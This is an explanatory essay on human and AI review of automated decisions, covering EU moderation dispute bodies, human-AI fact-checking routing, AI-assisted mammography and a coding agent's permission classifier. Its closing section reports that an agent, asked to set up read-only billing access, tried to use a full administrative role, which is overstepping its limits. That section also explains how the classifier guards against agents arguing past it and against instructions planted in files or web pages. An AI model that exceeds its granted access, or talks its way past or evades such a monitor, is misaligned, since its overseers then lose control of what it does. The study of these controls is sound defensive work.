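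### Reviewers who never see the post

Between April 2025 and March 2026, Appeals Centre Europe received more than 24,000 disputes and found about 12,400 of them eligible. Its results depended heavily on whether the platform sent the content:

| What the user disputed | Eligible disputes | Decided after seeing the content | Platform overturned in those cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension of an account | More than 5,000 | Fewer than 150 | 35% |
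| Removal of a post | About 2,000 | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Refusal to remove someone else's post | Nearly 5,000 | More than 2,100 | 63% |

When a platform doesn't supply the content within 30 days, the centre may issue a default decision in the user's favour. It issued 7,378 of these, 72% of all its decisions. If a post is still online, the centre can instead view it through the user's link, which helps explain why it could judge so many cases in which a platform had refused to remove a post.

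Account suspensions show why an explanation without evidence isn't enough. A platform may tell a user that it suspended them for hate speech, which identifies the rule but does not show whether they broke it. The centre therefore asks the platform for the last post that supposedly broke the rule. Platforms often reply that they cannot find it, and sometimes they send other information, such as the user's profile biography. Without the post, the reviewers have nothing to compare with the rule. The explanation fails Fok and Weld's standard because it does not let anyone verify the answer.

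A reviewer who has the evidence can settle such a case. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report November 2024 to August 2025* (2025) describes a Romanian user who challenged a TikTok suspension for hate speech in March 2025. TikTok supplied the video in May, the centre found that it did not degrade anyone from a protected group, and TikTok restored the account. In another case, from the Netherlands, the content showed that TikTok was right, because the user had praised throwing a brick into someone's apartment.

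Default decisions treat these two users alike. When the centre saw the content, it upheld about two thirds of suspensions. If the cases it couldn't see were similar, most default decisions about suspensions favoured users who had broken the rules. But they may not have been, because platforms might find it easier to supply evidence when they have a strong case. A default ruling is a reasonable response to a party that withholds evidence, but it shouldn't count as proof of a moderation error.

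Cases decided without a substantive legal review can affect comparisons of headline figures. Eder, Russo and colleagues report in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that User Rights, a Berlin dispute body, found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of proceedings concluded in 2025, but in 72.1% of cases where it carried out a substantive legal review. Where User Rights needed the restricted content from the platform, it made 66% of its decisions on the basis that information was missing.

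Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026) covers the year to September 2026, during which the centre received 43,000 disputes. The centre asked Google, which owns YouTube, for more than 850 pieces of content and received two. It reports some improvement from Meta on suspensions, but says users of all platforms often still cannot get a meaningful outcome.

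### Hate speech that platforms refused to remove

Appeals Centre Europe reviewed 1,433 posts that users had reported as hate speech and platforms had left up. It disagreed with the platform in 70% of cases. The rate was 83% for TikTok, 74% for Instagram, 61% for Facebook and 58% for YouTube.

Platforms are not necessarily wrong about 70% of the hate speech reports they reject, because organisations that campaign against hate speech submitted many of the disputes and presumably chose posts that they thought clearly broke the rules. Three such groups account for more than 1,000 of the cases in which the centre reviewed posts that platforms had left up. For reports of misinformation, the centre disagreed with the platforms in only 31% of cases, so it doesn't simply side with whoever complains.

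Some of these rulings are also matters of judgment. A French user reported a Facebook post claiming that people who do not identify as strictly male or female should consult a psychiatrist. Meta found no violation, but the centre overturned that decision, relying partly on the general principles behind Meta's policy. Another careful reader of the policy might have agreed with Meta.

The mix of cases can also affect the overall rate. In the year to September 2026, the centre overturned 74% of the decisions it could review, up from 59% in the previous report. Platforms' decisions may have become worse, but the mix of disputes also changed. Fraud and scams became the largest category, and EconoTimes' *EU Appeals Center Finds Rule Breaches in 86% of 1,000+ Scam Cases* (2026) reports that most scam posts in those disputes broke the platforms' rules.

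### Whether platforms carry out the rulings

A platform has to engage with a dispute body in good faith, but it doesn't have to follow its ruling. Paddy Leerssen of the University of Amsterdam told Tech Policy Press (2025) that the rulings are like advice.

Platforms vary widely in how often they comply with User Rights' recommendations. User Rights measures compliance by how often a platform ends up treating the content as recommended, including cases where User Rights agreed with the platform and cases where the platform backed down early. By that measure, Eder and colleagues put TikTok at nearly 90% and Meta's platforms at about 13%. They also report that complainants got what they wanted in 69% of cases at TikTok, 53% at LinkedIn and under 7% at Meta. Eder and Russo work for User Rights, which has an interest in platforms following its rulings, but their counting method is unlikely to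 explain a gap this large.

Appeals Centre Europe has less information because platforms do not consistently tell it how they responded to its decisions. It sent Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube more than 1,000 decisions on disputes from the three campaign groups, and knows of only a handful that they implemented. Its result for TikTok looks much worse than User Rights' figure, possibly because platforms are more willing to restore a user's own post than to delete somebody else's. Neither body has tested this explanation.

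Platforms sometimes leave posts online after the centre finds that they break the rules. After a Champions League football match between Liverpool and Galatasaray in March 2026, the organisation Vigilia Tech reported hundreds of racist comments on Instagram, many of which compared Black players to monkeys. The centre had reviewed 20 of them by the time of its report and found that all 20 broke Meta's rules, yet several stayed online. A news clip about the war in Ukraine with an AI-generated voiceover was still on TikTok weeks after the centre found that it broke TikTok's rules.

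Sterz and colleagues would not count an objection as real power to intervene if the organisation ignores it by default. A dispute body that deals with Meta is close to having only this kind of objection. It has trained staff and is independent of the platform, but it often lacks both the evidence to judge a case and the power to correct it. The platform is clearly the party formally responsible, since it made the decision and can reverse it. In practice, the user has to find the error, argue the case and wait an average of 65 days for a ruling that may change nothing.

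### The platforms' side

Platforms and their trade associations have several objections to this system, and some are reasonable.

Sharing more information about a removal can raise privacy and security concerns. CCIA, a technology industry association, argues in *DSA Recommendations on out of court dispute settlement bodies* (2024) that the law leaves it unclear how much information platforms must share to act in good faith. Under data protection law, platforms must also share no more personal data than necessary. These concerns are serious when the evidence includes other people's messages or reveals how a platform detects fraud, but much weaker when users ask for a review of their own post.

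Thomas Hughes, the chief executive of Appeals Centre Europe, says platforms also often blame "operational limitations" for missing evidence, according to Courthouse News' *Big Tech’s moderation mistakes are piling up in Europe’s appeals system*. Eder and colleagues agree that some platforms struggle to trace a decision fully because the records sit in separate systems. One dispute body, RTR-GmbH, reported that a complicated process for connecting with platforms hindered cooperation in about 44% of its admissible cases. But if a platform can't find the post behind a suspension, its own staff may be unable to check the suspension on internal appeal either.

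The strongest objection is about money. In *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU's Out-of-Court Dispute System* (2026), Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei of the Digital Trust and Safety Partnership, an industry group, point out that all eleven certified bodies are free for users, while the platform pays whether it wins or loses. The law allows a small fee for users, but a body that charged one would lose cases to those that didn't. They argue that this funding arrangement rewards quantity over quality. Google, Meta and TikTok have also warned of abuse and rising costs, according to MLex's *Online platforms warn EU content-dispute system at risk of abuse, needs clarity* (2025).

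Appeals Centre Europe has a financial incentive to rule for users. It charges platforms a fee for each dispute it decides, and users choose which body to use, so a body that often ruled against them might lose business. But the centre is a non-profit, and its start-up grant came from a trust that administers the Oversight Board, which Meta created and funded. That makes it hard to see the centre as simply hostile to platforms.

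Sullivan and colleagues support their case with a laboratory experiment by Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec, which turned content moderation into a game. The possibility of outside review made the players who acted as platforms more accurate. But complainants paid a substantial fee, refunded only if they won, and the rulings were binding. The DSA has neither feature in practice. The experiment therefore supports charging users, as the industry group suggests, but also supports binding rulings just as much. Lawmakers rejected binding rulings because they feared handing the work of courts to private bodies.

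*Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, an external study for the European Commission published in November 2026, concludes that the system works but needs clearer law, more consistent procedures and better cooperation. It identifies five problem areas, including the exchange of case information, fees and the implementation of rulings.

### Errors that nobody reports

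An appeal can only begin if somebody notices an error. When a platform wrongly removes a post, the author has a reason to complain. When it wrongly leaves up a scam or a threat that no one has reported, there is no decision to explain, so nobody receives a statement of reasons. The people harmed by a post may never see it, for example if strangers are spreading a rumour about them, or may not realise it is false until they have lost money. Kaiser's risk alerts have the same limitation, because there is no alert for the patients the model misses.

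Reporting illegal content on Facebook or Instagram has taken 11 to 20 clicks, and the European Commission found that many users gave up (Ströbele Romero, 2026, *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*). On November 30, 2026, the Commission made a set of promises from Meta legally binding, and Meta has four months to carry them out (European Commission, *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). Meta will cut the reporting process to two clicks, and people who appeal against a moderation decision will get a text box and be able to attach up to three files.

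The changes should bring more errors to Meta's attention and let users supply context that a moderator or classifier missed, but they don't settle how Meta will handle that information. Martha Dimitratou, whose organisation Repro Uncensored has documented more than 700 reports of online censorship across Europe this year, told Ströbele Romero that Meta should explain who will examine the evidence and how much of that work it will automate.

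Organised searches can find some of what individual users miss. The Slovak association digiQ collected posts attacking Roma, migrants, gay people and religious minorities. Appeals Centre Europe found that 84% of the posts it reviewed broke the platform's hate speech rules. Most were in Slovak, and automated filters had missed them or never assessed them. Hughes told Courthouse News that many failures seem to come from limited language expertise and too little attention to context, and that some users replace slurs with symbols to get past the filters.

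Campaign groups look for the kinds of content they care about, in languages they read. Estimating how much harmful content stays up would require judging a random sample of all posts, including those nobody reported. Appeals cannot provide that estimate, even if appealing becomes easier.

### What users and platforms learn

A reason can be useful even when the removal was correct, because it teaches the user the rule. The best-known evidence predates the DSA. *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, 2019) analysed 32 million posts on Reddit, where volunteers moderate most communities. When moderators explained removals, users were less likely to have later posts removed. Explanations from bots worked about as well as those from people, which matters for platforms that handle millions of removals a day.

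The study was observational, so part of the difference may come from which moderators chose to give explanations and which users received them. A later study, *Bystanders of Online Moderation* (Jhaver, Rathi and Saha, 2024), compared similar users in two large Reddit communities and found that those who had seen explanations given to others went on to post more. A statement of reasons under the DSA goes privately to the person concerned, so other users can learn from it only if they search the database.

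The reason must also be correct to teach users the rules. If the Czech photographer had accepted Facebook's decision, they might have concluded that Meta forbids even blurred nudity and stopped posting pictures that the rules allow. Facebook would then have removed fewer of their later posts, which would look like successful teaching. A very precise reason also helps people who want to evade the filters as much as those who want to comply.

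What the platforms learn is less clear. Eder and colleagues argue that platforms with enough staff and the right tools could use the rulings to clarify policies they apply inconsistently, adjust the thresholds of their automated systems and update the training of moderators. They give no example of a platform that has changed a classifier because of a ruling. Article 21 does not require platforms to make such changes. Elsewhere, the DSA lists carrying out such rulings as one way for the largest platforms to reduce risks to society, which gives regulators some leverage.

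The dispute bodies mostly correct one case at a time. Appeals Centre Europe does not include general policy observations in its decisions, though it publishes patterns in its reports and has sent examples to the Commission. Platforms might still learn privately from their own 50 million reversals, but these would train a system mainly on the mistakes that users contest. The reversals would contain little about groups who seldom appeal and nothing about harmful posts that nobody reported.

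Dispute fees also give platforms little reason to change. At the rate Shahi and colleagues recorded, the eight social media platforms would take about 2.4 billion moderation actions a year, or roughly 100,000 for every dispute that Appeals Centre Europe received in the year to March 2026. A platform could pay the fees for all of those disputes, lose most of them and still spend less than it would on changing its moderation system.

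## Reviewers who share fact-checking and screening with an AI

A user who appeals a removal has to find the platform's error without help. Companies and hospitals also pay reviewers to look for errors, often alongside an AI that assesses the same items. Someone then has to decide which items the reviewers get and how much of the AI's assessment they see.

Researchers at Google DeepMind tested both choices on a fact-checking task (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025, *Human-AI Complementarity*). People and an AI rated whether sentences written by Google's chatbot were accurate. AI companies use ratings like these to train and evaluate their models, so a wrong rating can reward a model for a false statement. When a sentence went to people, their verdict was final, so they were both recipients and actors.

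### Dividing the sentences by the AI's confidence

The test used 1,918 sentences from replies the chatbot gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three raters trained in fact-checking labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label counted as the right answer.

The AI rater was a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro with extra training. It split a sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, explained whether they supported each claim, and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on every sentence, discarded badly formatted results and took the most common verdict. The AI's confidence was the share of the remaining runs that gave that verdict. For example, if 20 of 33 runs rated a sentence accurate, the verdict was "accurate" with a confidence of 61%.

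The human raters were 475 people recruited through Prolific, a website that supplies research participants. They took a short tutorial and a quiz, but did not need fact-checking experience. Each sentence got 5.5 human ratings on average.

The AI was right about 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual people and 80.6% for their majority verdict.

Jain and colleagues instead accepted the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and used the human majority's verdict otherwise. This sent 280 sentences, or 15%, to people. On those sentences, the human majority was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%, a difference of about 30 correct verdicts. Accuracy on the whole set rose to 89.3%, significantly better than the AI alone.

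The combination worked for two reasons. The AI's confidence was a fairly good guide to its accuracy, so the rule could find the sentences the AI was likely to get wrong. People also did worse than usual on those sentences, but their accuracy fell much less than the AI's. If either condition failed, routing by confidence would give people the wrong items or items they could judge no better than the AI.

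The gain may be slightly flattering, because the researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the result.

### Showing the evidence without the verdict

The next experiments tested whether the AI could help people with the sentences it had handed over to them. This was awkward because the AI was less accurate on those sentences than the people were.

The researchers split raters into ten groups averaging 72 people each. One group worked unaided. The others saw different parts of the AI's output, such as its search results, the quotations it had selected, its reasoning, its verdicts or its confidence. One group saw a "debate" between two AI outputs supporting opposite verdicts.

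The table gives individual accuracy on the 280 low-confidence sentences for three of the groups. The 45% is an estimate calculated from the other published figures.

| What raters saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

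Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did best when the AI was right, but far worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. Adding the AI's confidence score did not fix this overreliance. Showing a verdict with a confidence score but no reasoning also led to significant overreliance, although showing only a verdict did not. Search results and quotations were the only form of help that improved accuracy when the AI was right without reducing it when the AI was wrong.

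A quotation lets a rater check the AI's claim, and some explanations help doctors for the same reason. A quotation can be useful even when the AI has drawn the wrong conclusion from it. The debate didn't cause overreliance either, but it didn't help, and raters may have ignored it because it was so long.

The advantage of evidence is less certain than the table suggests. Evidence beat working unaided, but the p-value of 0.023 is weak support when nine forms of help are each compared. It was significantly better than only two of the other eight forms, the debate and the verdict with confidence. The harm from showing reasoning and verdicts together is much better established (p < 0.001).

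Even when the researchers offered raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay for reaching 80% accuracy, those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still relied on them too much. Higher stakes did reduce overreliance in the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, but a rater who tries harder at fact-checking may still not find the answer.

### When the raters improved

Jain and colleagues repeated the evidence condition with 264 people to get enough ratings for a majority vote. Together, these raters and the AI reached 91.3% accuracy on the whole set, compared with 89.3% for the AI and the original unaided raters. However, people from the earlier experiments could take part again, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

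A later round suggests that much of it did. By then, unaided raters and the AI together reached 90.3%, about the same as the 90.5% for raters with search results and quotations. Raters who saw everything, including the verdict and confidence, reached only 88.9%. Hiding the verdict therefore seems wise for experienced reviewers as well as beginners, but experienced reviewers may not need the evidence the AI collects.

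Two follow-up studies, both co-led by Rishub Jain, had less success with routing. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) set the confidence thresholds on one group of questions and tested them on 952 others. The questions covered general knowledge, long documents and the detection of deception. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time and the human majority 49.9%. Together they reached 69.3%, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so there was little to gain from combining them. On the deception tasks, the AI's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

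The second follow-up had more room for improvement. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items, including plans by AI agents that might be unsafe. The human majority scored 62.5% and Anthropic's Sonnet model 65.3%, but the two made different mistakes. A router that always picked whichever was right would have scored 78.0%. The routers the researchers built scored, on average, 0.3 points lower than the better of the two sources alone, even when the researchers picked the best routing rule for each set-up after seeing the test results.

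Shi and colleagues also gave people three possible answers from Sonnet, each with a short rationale. They shuffled the answers and hid the model's confidence to discourage people from deferring to it. On the questions that Sonnet got wrong on its own, the human majority was right 36.7% of the time without help and 20.6% with it. For detailed plans that were unsafe, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2%. The help in this study consisted of answers or partial answers, and the researchers suggest next trying evidence without a verdict.

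In all three studies, most participants were crowd workers, who may be easier to sway than specialists. The DeepMind result is still the best evidence that dividing work according to the AI's confidence can help, but it comes from a task where the AI could look things up and its confidence was a useful guide to its accuracy.

### Mammograms read by one radiologist or two

In Sweden's breast cancer screening programme, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. This catches cancers that one reader would miss, but most of the women have no cancer and many countries are short of radiologists. The MASAI trial tested whether an AI could decide which mammograms needed a second reader.

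About 106,000 women took part between April 2021 and December 2022. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to standard double reading. For the other half, an AI system called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe the rule in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, their interim analysis:

| AI risk score | Radiologists | What they saw from the AI |
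|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | One | The score |
| 8 or 9 | One | The score, then marks on suspicious areas |
| 10 | Two | The score, then marks on suspicious areas |
| Highest 1% of risk | Two | The same, with an instruction to recall the woman for tests unless the alarm was obviously false |

Readers already knew the score when they examined the scan, but they turned on the AI's marks only at the end, after forming an impression of the image. A radiologist can easily check a mark by looking again at the circled spot.

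*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that 7.2% of the scans in the AI group scored 10. Radiologists made 61,248 readings in that group and 109,692 in the group without AI, a reduction of 44.2%. The interim reduction, among the first 80,000 women, was almost the same. Radiologists still found more cancers with the AI, 338 compared with 262, and raised a similar number of false alarms, 772 compared with 765.

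*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results on interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with the AI and 1.76 without it, which is 12% fewer, but the difference was not statistically significant. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with the AI and 73.8% without it.

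Those percentages count a cancer only if it was found at screening or soon afterwards. The published rates imply about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other group. The AI group had 76 more cancers detected at screening but only about 11 fewer later. Since the groups were randomly assigned, they should have started with similar numbers of cancers. If screening had missed the extra cancers, many would probably have surfaced after the follow-up ended, and some might never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues found that most of the extra cancers were small invasive tumours and that the least aggressive type of pre-invasive cancer did not increase, which suggests that finding them early was worthwhile.

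The trial tested the whole package, so nobody can tell how much each part contributed. The researchers let radiologists see the scores to make them more suspicious of high-risk scans and less likely to raise false alarms on low-risk ones. This relies on the same effect of rarity as in the cell-sorting experiments. It also means that a radiologist who reads a low-risk scan alone has been told to expect nothing.

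Radiologists often overrode the AI's warnings. They recalled only 38.9% of the women in the highest-risk 1%, despite the instruction to recall all but the obvious false alarms. Experienced specialists looking at a clear image are much better placed to reject a warning than a crowd worker checking an obscure factual claim.

Unlike DeepMind's rule, the Swedish rule has a radiologist read every scan, even when the AI rates cancer as very unlikely, so a radiologist has at least one chance to notice each of the AI's misses. But a radiologist who reads a scan alone is the only person who can catch the miss, and has no colleague to share the blame.

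### Policy reasons for content moderators

Social media platforms immediately remove posts that their software flags with high confidence and leave other suspected violations to trained moderators, as Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) explain in *Explainability and Hate Speech*. Moderators also handle users' appeals. They review each post in seconds, so an explanation has to be quick to read.

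Calabrese and colleagues asked 25 professional moderators at Snapchat to judge 2,400 posts each. For a third of the posts, the moderators saw no explanation. For another third, they saw the general policy rule that the post supposedly broke. For the rest, they saw a structured explanation that tagged the relevant words. If a post compared immigrants to parasites, the tags would mark "immigrants" as the target and the comparison as dehumanising.

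Structured explanations saved 1.34 of the usual 18 seconds per post (7.4%), or about 22 minutes per thousand posts. The general rule saved no time, and 80% of the moderators said they looked at it only when in doubt. The moderators already knew the policy, so they learned nothing new from the rule, but the tags helped them find the words that mattered.

Neither kind of explanation changed accuracy significantly. The researchers included some wrong explanations, but these were a mild test because half of them accompanied posts that broke the policy for a different reason, so a moderator who believed the explanation would still decide correctly. The 10% of posts that broke no rule were a better test, and accuracy did not noticeably fall on those either. People prepared the explanations because the best model available at the time was too unreliable, so the experiment measured the value of mostly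 good explanations.

Language models can now write such reasons themselves. Neumann (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, describes OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, a model that takes a written policy and a post and returns a decision with an explanation. The model in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) produces a verdict, a probability and its reasoning. A platform could use the probability to decide which posts need a moderator. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) recommends keeping human experts for hard cases, such as those involving cultural context or unclear intent, and showing the experts the model's reasons and the relevant policy clauses.

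Exact quotations from the policy make these reasons easier to check. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) asked models to follow each decision with two or three sentences of explanation and the relevant policy passages, copied word for word. A moderator can quickly confirm that a quoted rule exists, but still has to judge whether it fits the post. The paper also instructed the models not to describe their reasoning or any alternatives they had considered. This keeps the text short, but a moderator would not learn from it that a decision had been close. And because the model writes the explanation after deciding, the explanation may not accurately reflect how it reached the decision.

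An AI system can also give a correct quotation and still make a bad decision. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) warns that models may apply written policies too rigidly and overlook context. Neumann argues that putting the rules in a model's instructions cannot fully control what the model does.

The DeepMind results suggest giving moderators the post and the relevant clauses without the model's verdict. That would be only a partial remedy, because moderators would still know that a person or an automated system had flagged the post for possibly breaking a rule.

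### Errors the AI makes with confidence

Routing by confidence has a limit that better reviewers cannot remove. The DeepMind figures show how large it can be:

| | Sentences | AI errors |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence of 62% or less, sent to people | 280 | about 111 |
| Confidence above 62%, AI's verdict stands | 1,638 | about 125 |
| Total | 1,918 | about 236 |

More than half of the AI's errors were in sentences that no person would check. Even if the reviewers had judged all 280 of their sentences perfectly, accuracy on the whole set would have been only 93.5%. The models of late 2026 make fewer mistakes than this one, but their confident mistakes limit accuracy in the same way. Shi and colleagues also caution that confidence-based routing may keep such errors away from human reviewers.

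Raising the threshold would send more of these errors to people, along with many more correct verdicts that people might overturn. In the first DeepMind experiment, the combination stopped beating the AI alone once the threshold reached about 74%.

Checking a random sample of the confident verdicts is a better way to find out what the rule misses. A 10% sample would mean reading 164 more sentences, and the AI would have misjudged about 12 or 13 of them. Correcting those would fix only a tenth of the hidden errors. The main benefit would be an estimate of the error rate among confident verdicts, which was about 7.6% here. The margin of error would be about 4 percentage points either way, small enough for a company to tell whether it had a serious problem. If the errors clustered in one subject, such as medicine, the company could have people check all confident verdicts on that subject.

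The sample needs better reviewers than the ordinary queue. The published accuracies imply that the crowd's majority verdict was right on about 82% of the confident sentences, compared with 92% for the AI. If the crowd's verdicts replaced the AI's in the sample, errors would rise from about 12 to 29. A company would do better to use specialists like the three trained raters who set the right answers, and have them work without seeing the AI's verdict.

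The same problem arises in breast screening if the AI clears low-risk scans by itself. In a Spanish study of 31,301 women, no radiologist read the scans that Transpara rated low-risk, according to AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. Workload fell by 63.6%, more than in Sweden. Detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, and the recall rate rose from 4.8% to 5.5%.

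*AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study* estimates what such a rule could miss, using past scans from 99,489 women in Norway. If radiologists had skipped every scan with a score of 1 to 7, they would have read 70.8% fewer scans and missed 21 of the 688 cancers that screening had found. The researchers could count those 21 only because radiologists had read the low-scoring scans. A programme that stopped reading them would learn of such misses only when women developed symptoms or came back for a later screening, unless it kept sending a random sample of those scans to a radiologist.

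On social media, a random check would also cover wrong removals that users never appeal against.

It is unfair to blame reviewers for errors that the routing rule never sent them. The people who set the threshold can change it, so they should be responsible. But Sterz and colleagues hold that responsibility also requires knowledge, and without a random sample, those people don't know how many errors their rule lets through.

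## Approving a coding agent's commands: the user or a classifier

A coding agent is an AI model that writes software and operates the computer it works on. It can delete files or send data elsewhere within seconds, so each action has to be checked beforehand, whereas fact-checkers and radiologists judge finished sentences and scans.

In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the user used to check the agent's commands. Since August 2026, a second AI model has checked them by default for most subscribers. Anthropic has tested both on the same dangerous commands, so an end user and an automated monitor can be compared directly.

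### Permission prompts

In Manual mode, Claude Code stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network. It shows the user the proposed action and waits for approval. The user both receives the explanation and acts on it, as a treating doctor does.

Many approval prompts are for shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. The text of a command doesn't always show what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a routine-looking prompt to run a short setup script. Approving it runs whatever code the script contains. Of the 290 incident reports the paper analyses, 105 involved a failure of user review. In 80 of those, users had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files.

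Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most commands are harmless, so the high rate doesn't by itself prove carelessness. But 62% of users had at some point turned off the prompts or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off. Anthropic calls the problem approval fatigue, which resembles the alert fatigue that led Kaiser to keep its risk scores away from ward staff. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, adds that people may keep approving because of a deadline, so repeated approval isn't good evidence of trust.

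*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the other developers, 67% did, and the difference was not statistically significant.

Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review. Of these developers, 70% often did so for some type of action, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear of more problems and approve more actions.

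### How auto mode decides

Anthropic introduced auto mode as an early preview in March 2026 and made it the default on its Pro, Max and Team plans on August 14. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, newer versions of Claude Code start terminal sessions in auto mode on other plans too, unless a setting overrides this. An action can go through five steps:

1. **Rules.** Fixed rules settle the simple cases. Reading files and editing most files within the project need no further check, and users can add rules that always allow, always forbid or always prompt for a particular action. Auto mode ignores very broad allow rules, such as one that lets any Python program run, because they would exempt the most dangerous commands.
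2. **Fast filter.** For everything else, a classifier (an AI model that sorts actions into safe and unsafe) gives a one-word answer on whether to block the action. Its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
3. **Second look.** If the filter says to block, the classifier considers the same material again, this time reasoning step by step.
4. **Denial.** If the second look agrees, the action does not run. The agent gets a message to that effect, with an instruction to find a safer approach and not to work around the block.
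5. **Fallback.** After 3 denials in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

Adding the second look greatly reduces false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports a test on 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions. The filter alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the second look reduced this to 0.4%. On a separate set of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, the second look raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%.

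Auto mode originally gave the agent a reason when it blocked an action. In newer versions, the agent usually gets only the words "Blocked by classifier", according to Anthropic's documentation. A specific reason would help a well-meaning agent choose a safer method, but could also help a misbehaving agent disguise its next attempt. The user can see most denied actions in a list and retry them with manual approval.

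Anthropic describes a case from its own offices in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data. Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control of the account, and auto mode blocked the attempt.

### Why the classifier doesn't see the agent's explanation

The classifier reads the user's messages, the project's standing instructions, and most of the actions the agent has taken or wants to take. Auto mode does not show the classifier the agent's messages, the agent's descriptions of its commands, or the results of those commands, such as the contents of a file or web page.

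Anthropic withholds the agent's messages from the classifier because the agent could use them to talk it into a bad decision. For example, the agent might write that a deletion is safe because the user implicitly approved it earlier. Command results are a risk because they can contain instructions that an outsider planted in a file or web page.

The classifier did worse on the test of overreaching actions when Anthropic also gave it the agent's messages and command results. Anthropic added the two together, so the test doesn't show how much the agent's explanations alone hurt the classifier's performance. When Anthropic left out both of these and the user's messages, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly requested.

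The AI's reasoning and verdicts similarly misled raters in the DeepMind fact-checking experiments. The command is also better evidence than the agent's description of it, because the command is what the computer will run.

The classifier loses some useful information this way. If the agent tries to cancel a job by its number, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the number or invented it. Some other monitors read an agent's reasoning, and Anthropic considers the two approaches complementary, since a harmful intention may show in the reasoning before any single action looks dangerous.

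### One dangerous command per tester

To compare the classifier with human reviewers, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers, recruited through a research vendor, to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and nothing dangerous ran. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not what it was measuring.

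The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that the classifier alone stopped 800 and the testers alone stopped 6. The remaining figures follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

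The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's block rate did not change.

Testers who had seen few prompts still approved about 83% of the dangerous commands, so fatigue within the session can't fully explain the approvals. Some testers may have brought a habit of clicking "approve" from earlier work. Others may not have understood the commands, or may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do harm.

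### Adding a person to the classifier

If every command had needed approval from both the tester and the classifier, the two would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6%. The classifier alone stopped 89.0%, so the testers added about half a percentage point.

This is partly because the testers caught few commands of any kind, but they were also worse at catching the ones the classifier missed. They blocked 14.6% of the commands that the classifier caught and 5.2% of those it missed (6 of 116). If their mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116. Commands that the classifier wrongly rates as harmless probably tend to look harmless to people too.

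Those 6 extra catches took 1,053 sessions of answering prompts, or about 175 sessions each. Every session in the study contained a dangerous command. Such commands are presumably much rarer in ordinary work, so each extra catch there would take far more prompts. Diffusion of responsibility could also make people less careful.

Another option is to show the person only the actions that the classifier flags. The person then never sees the actions it should have flagged but didn't, and may approve one that it was right to flag.

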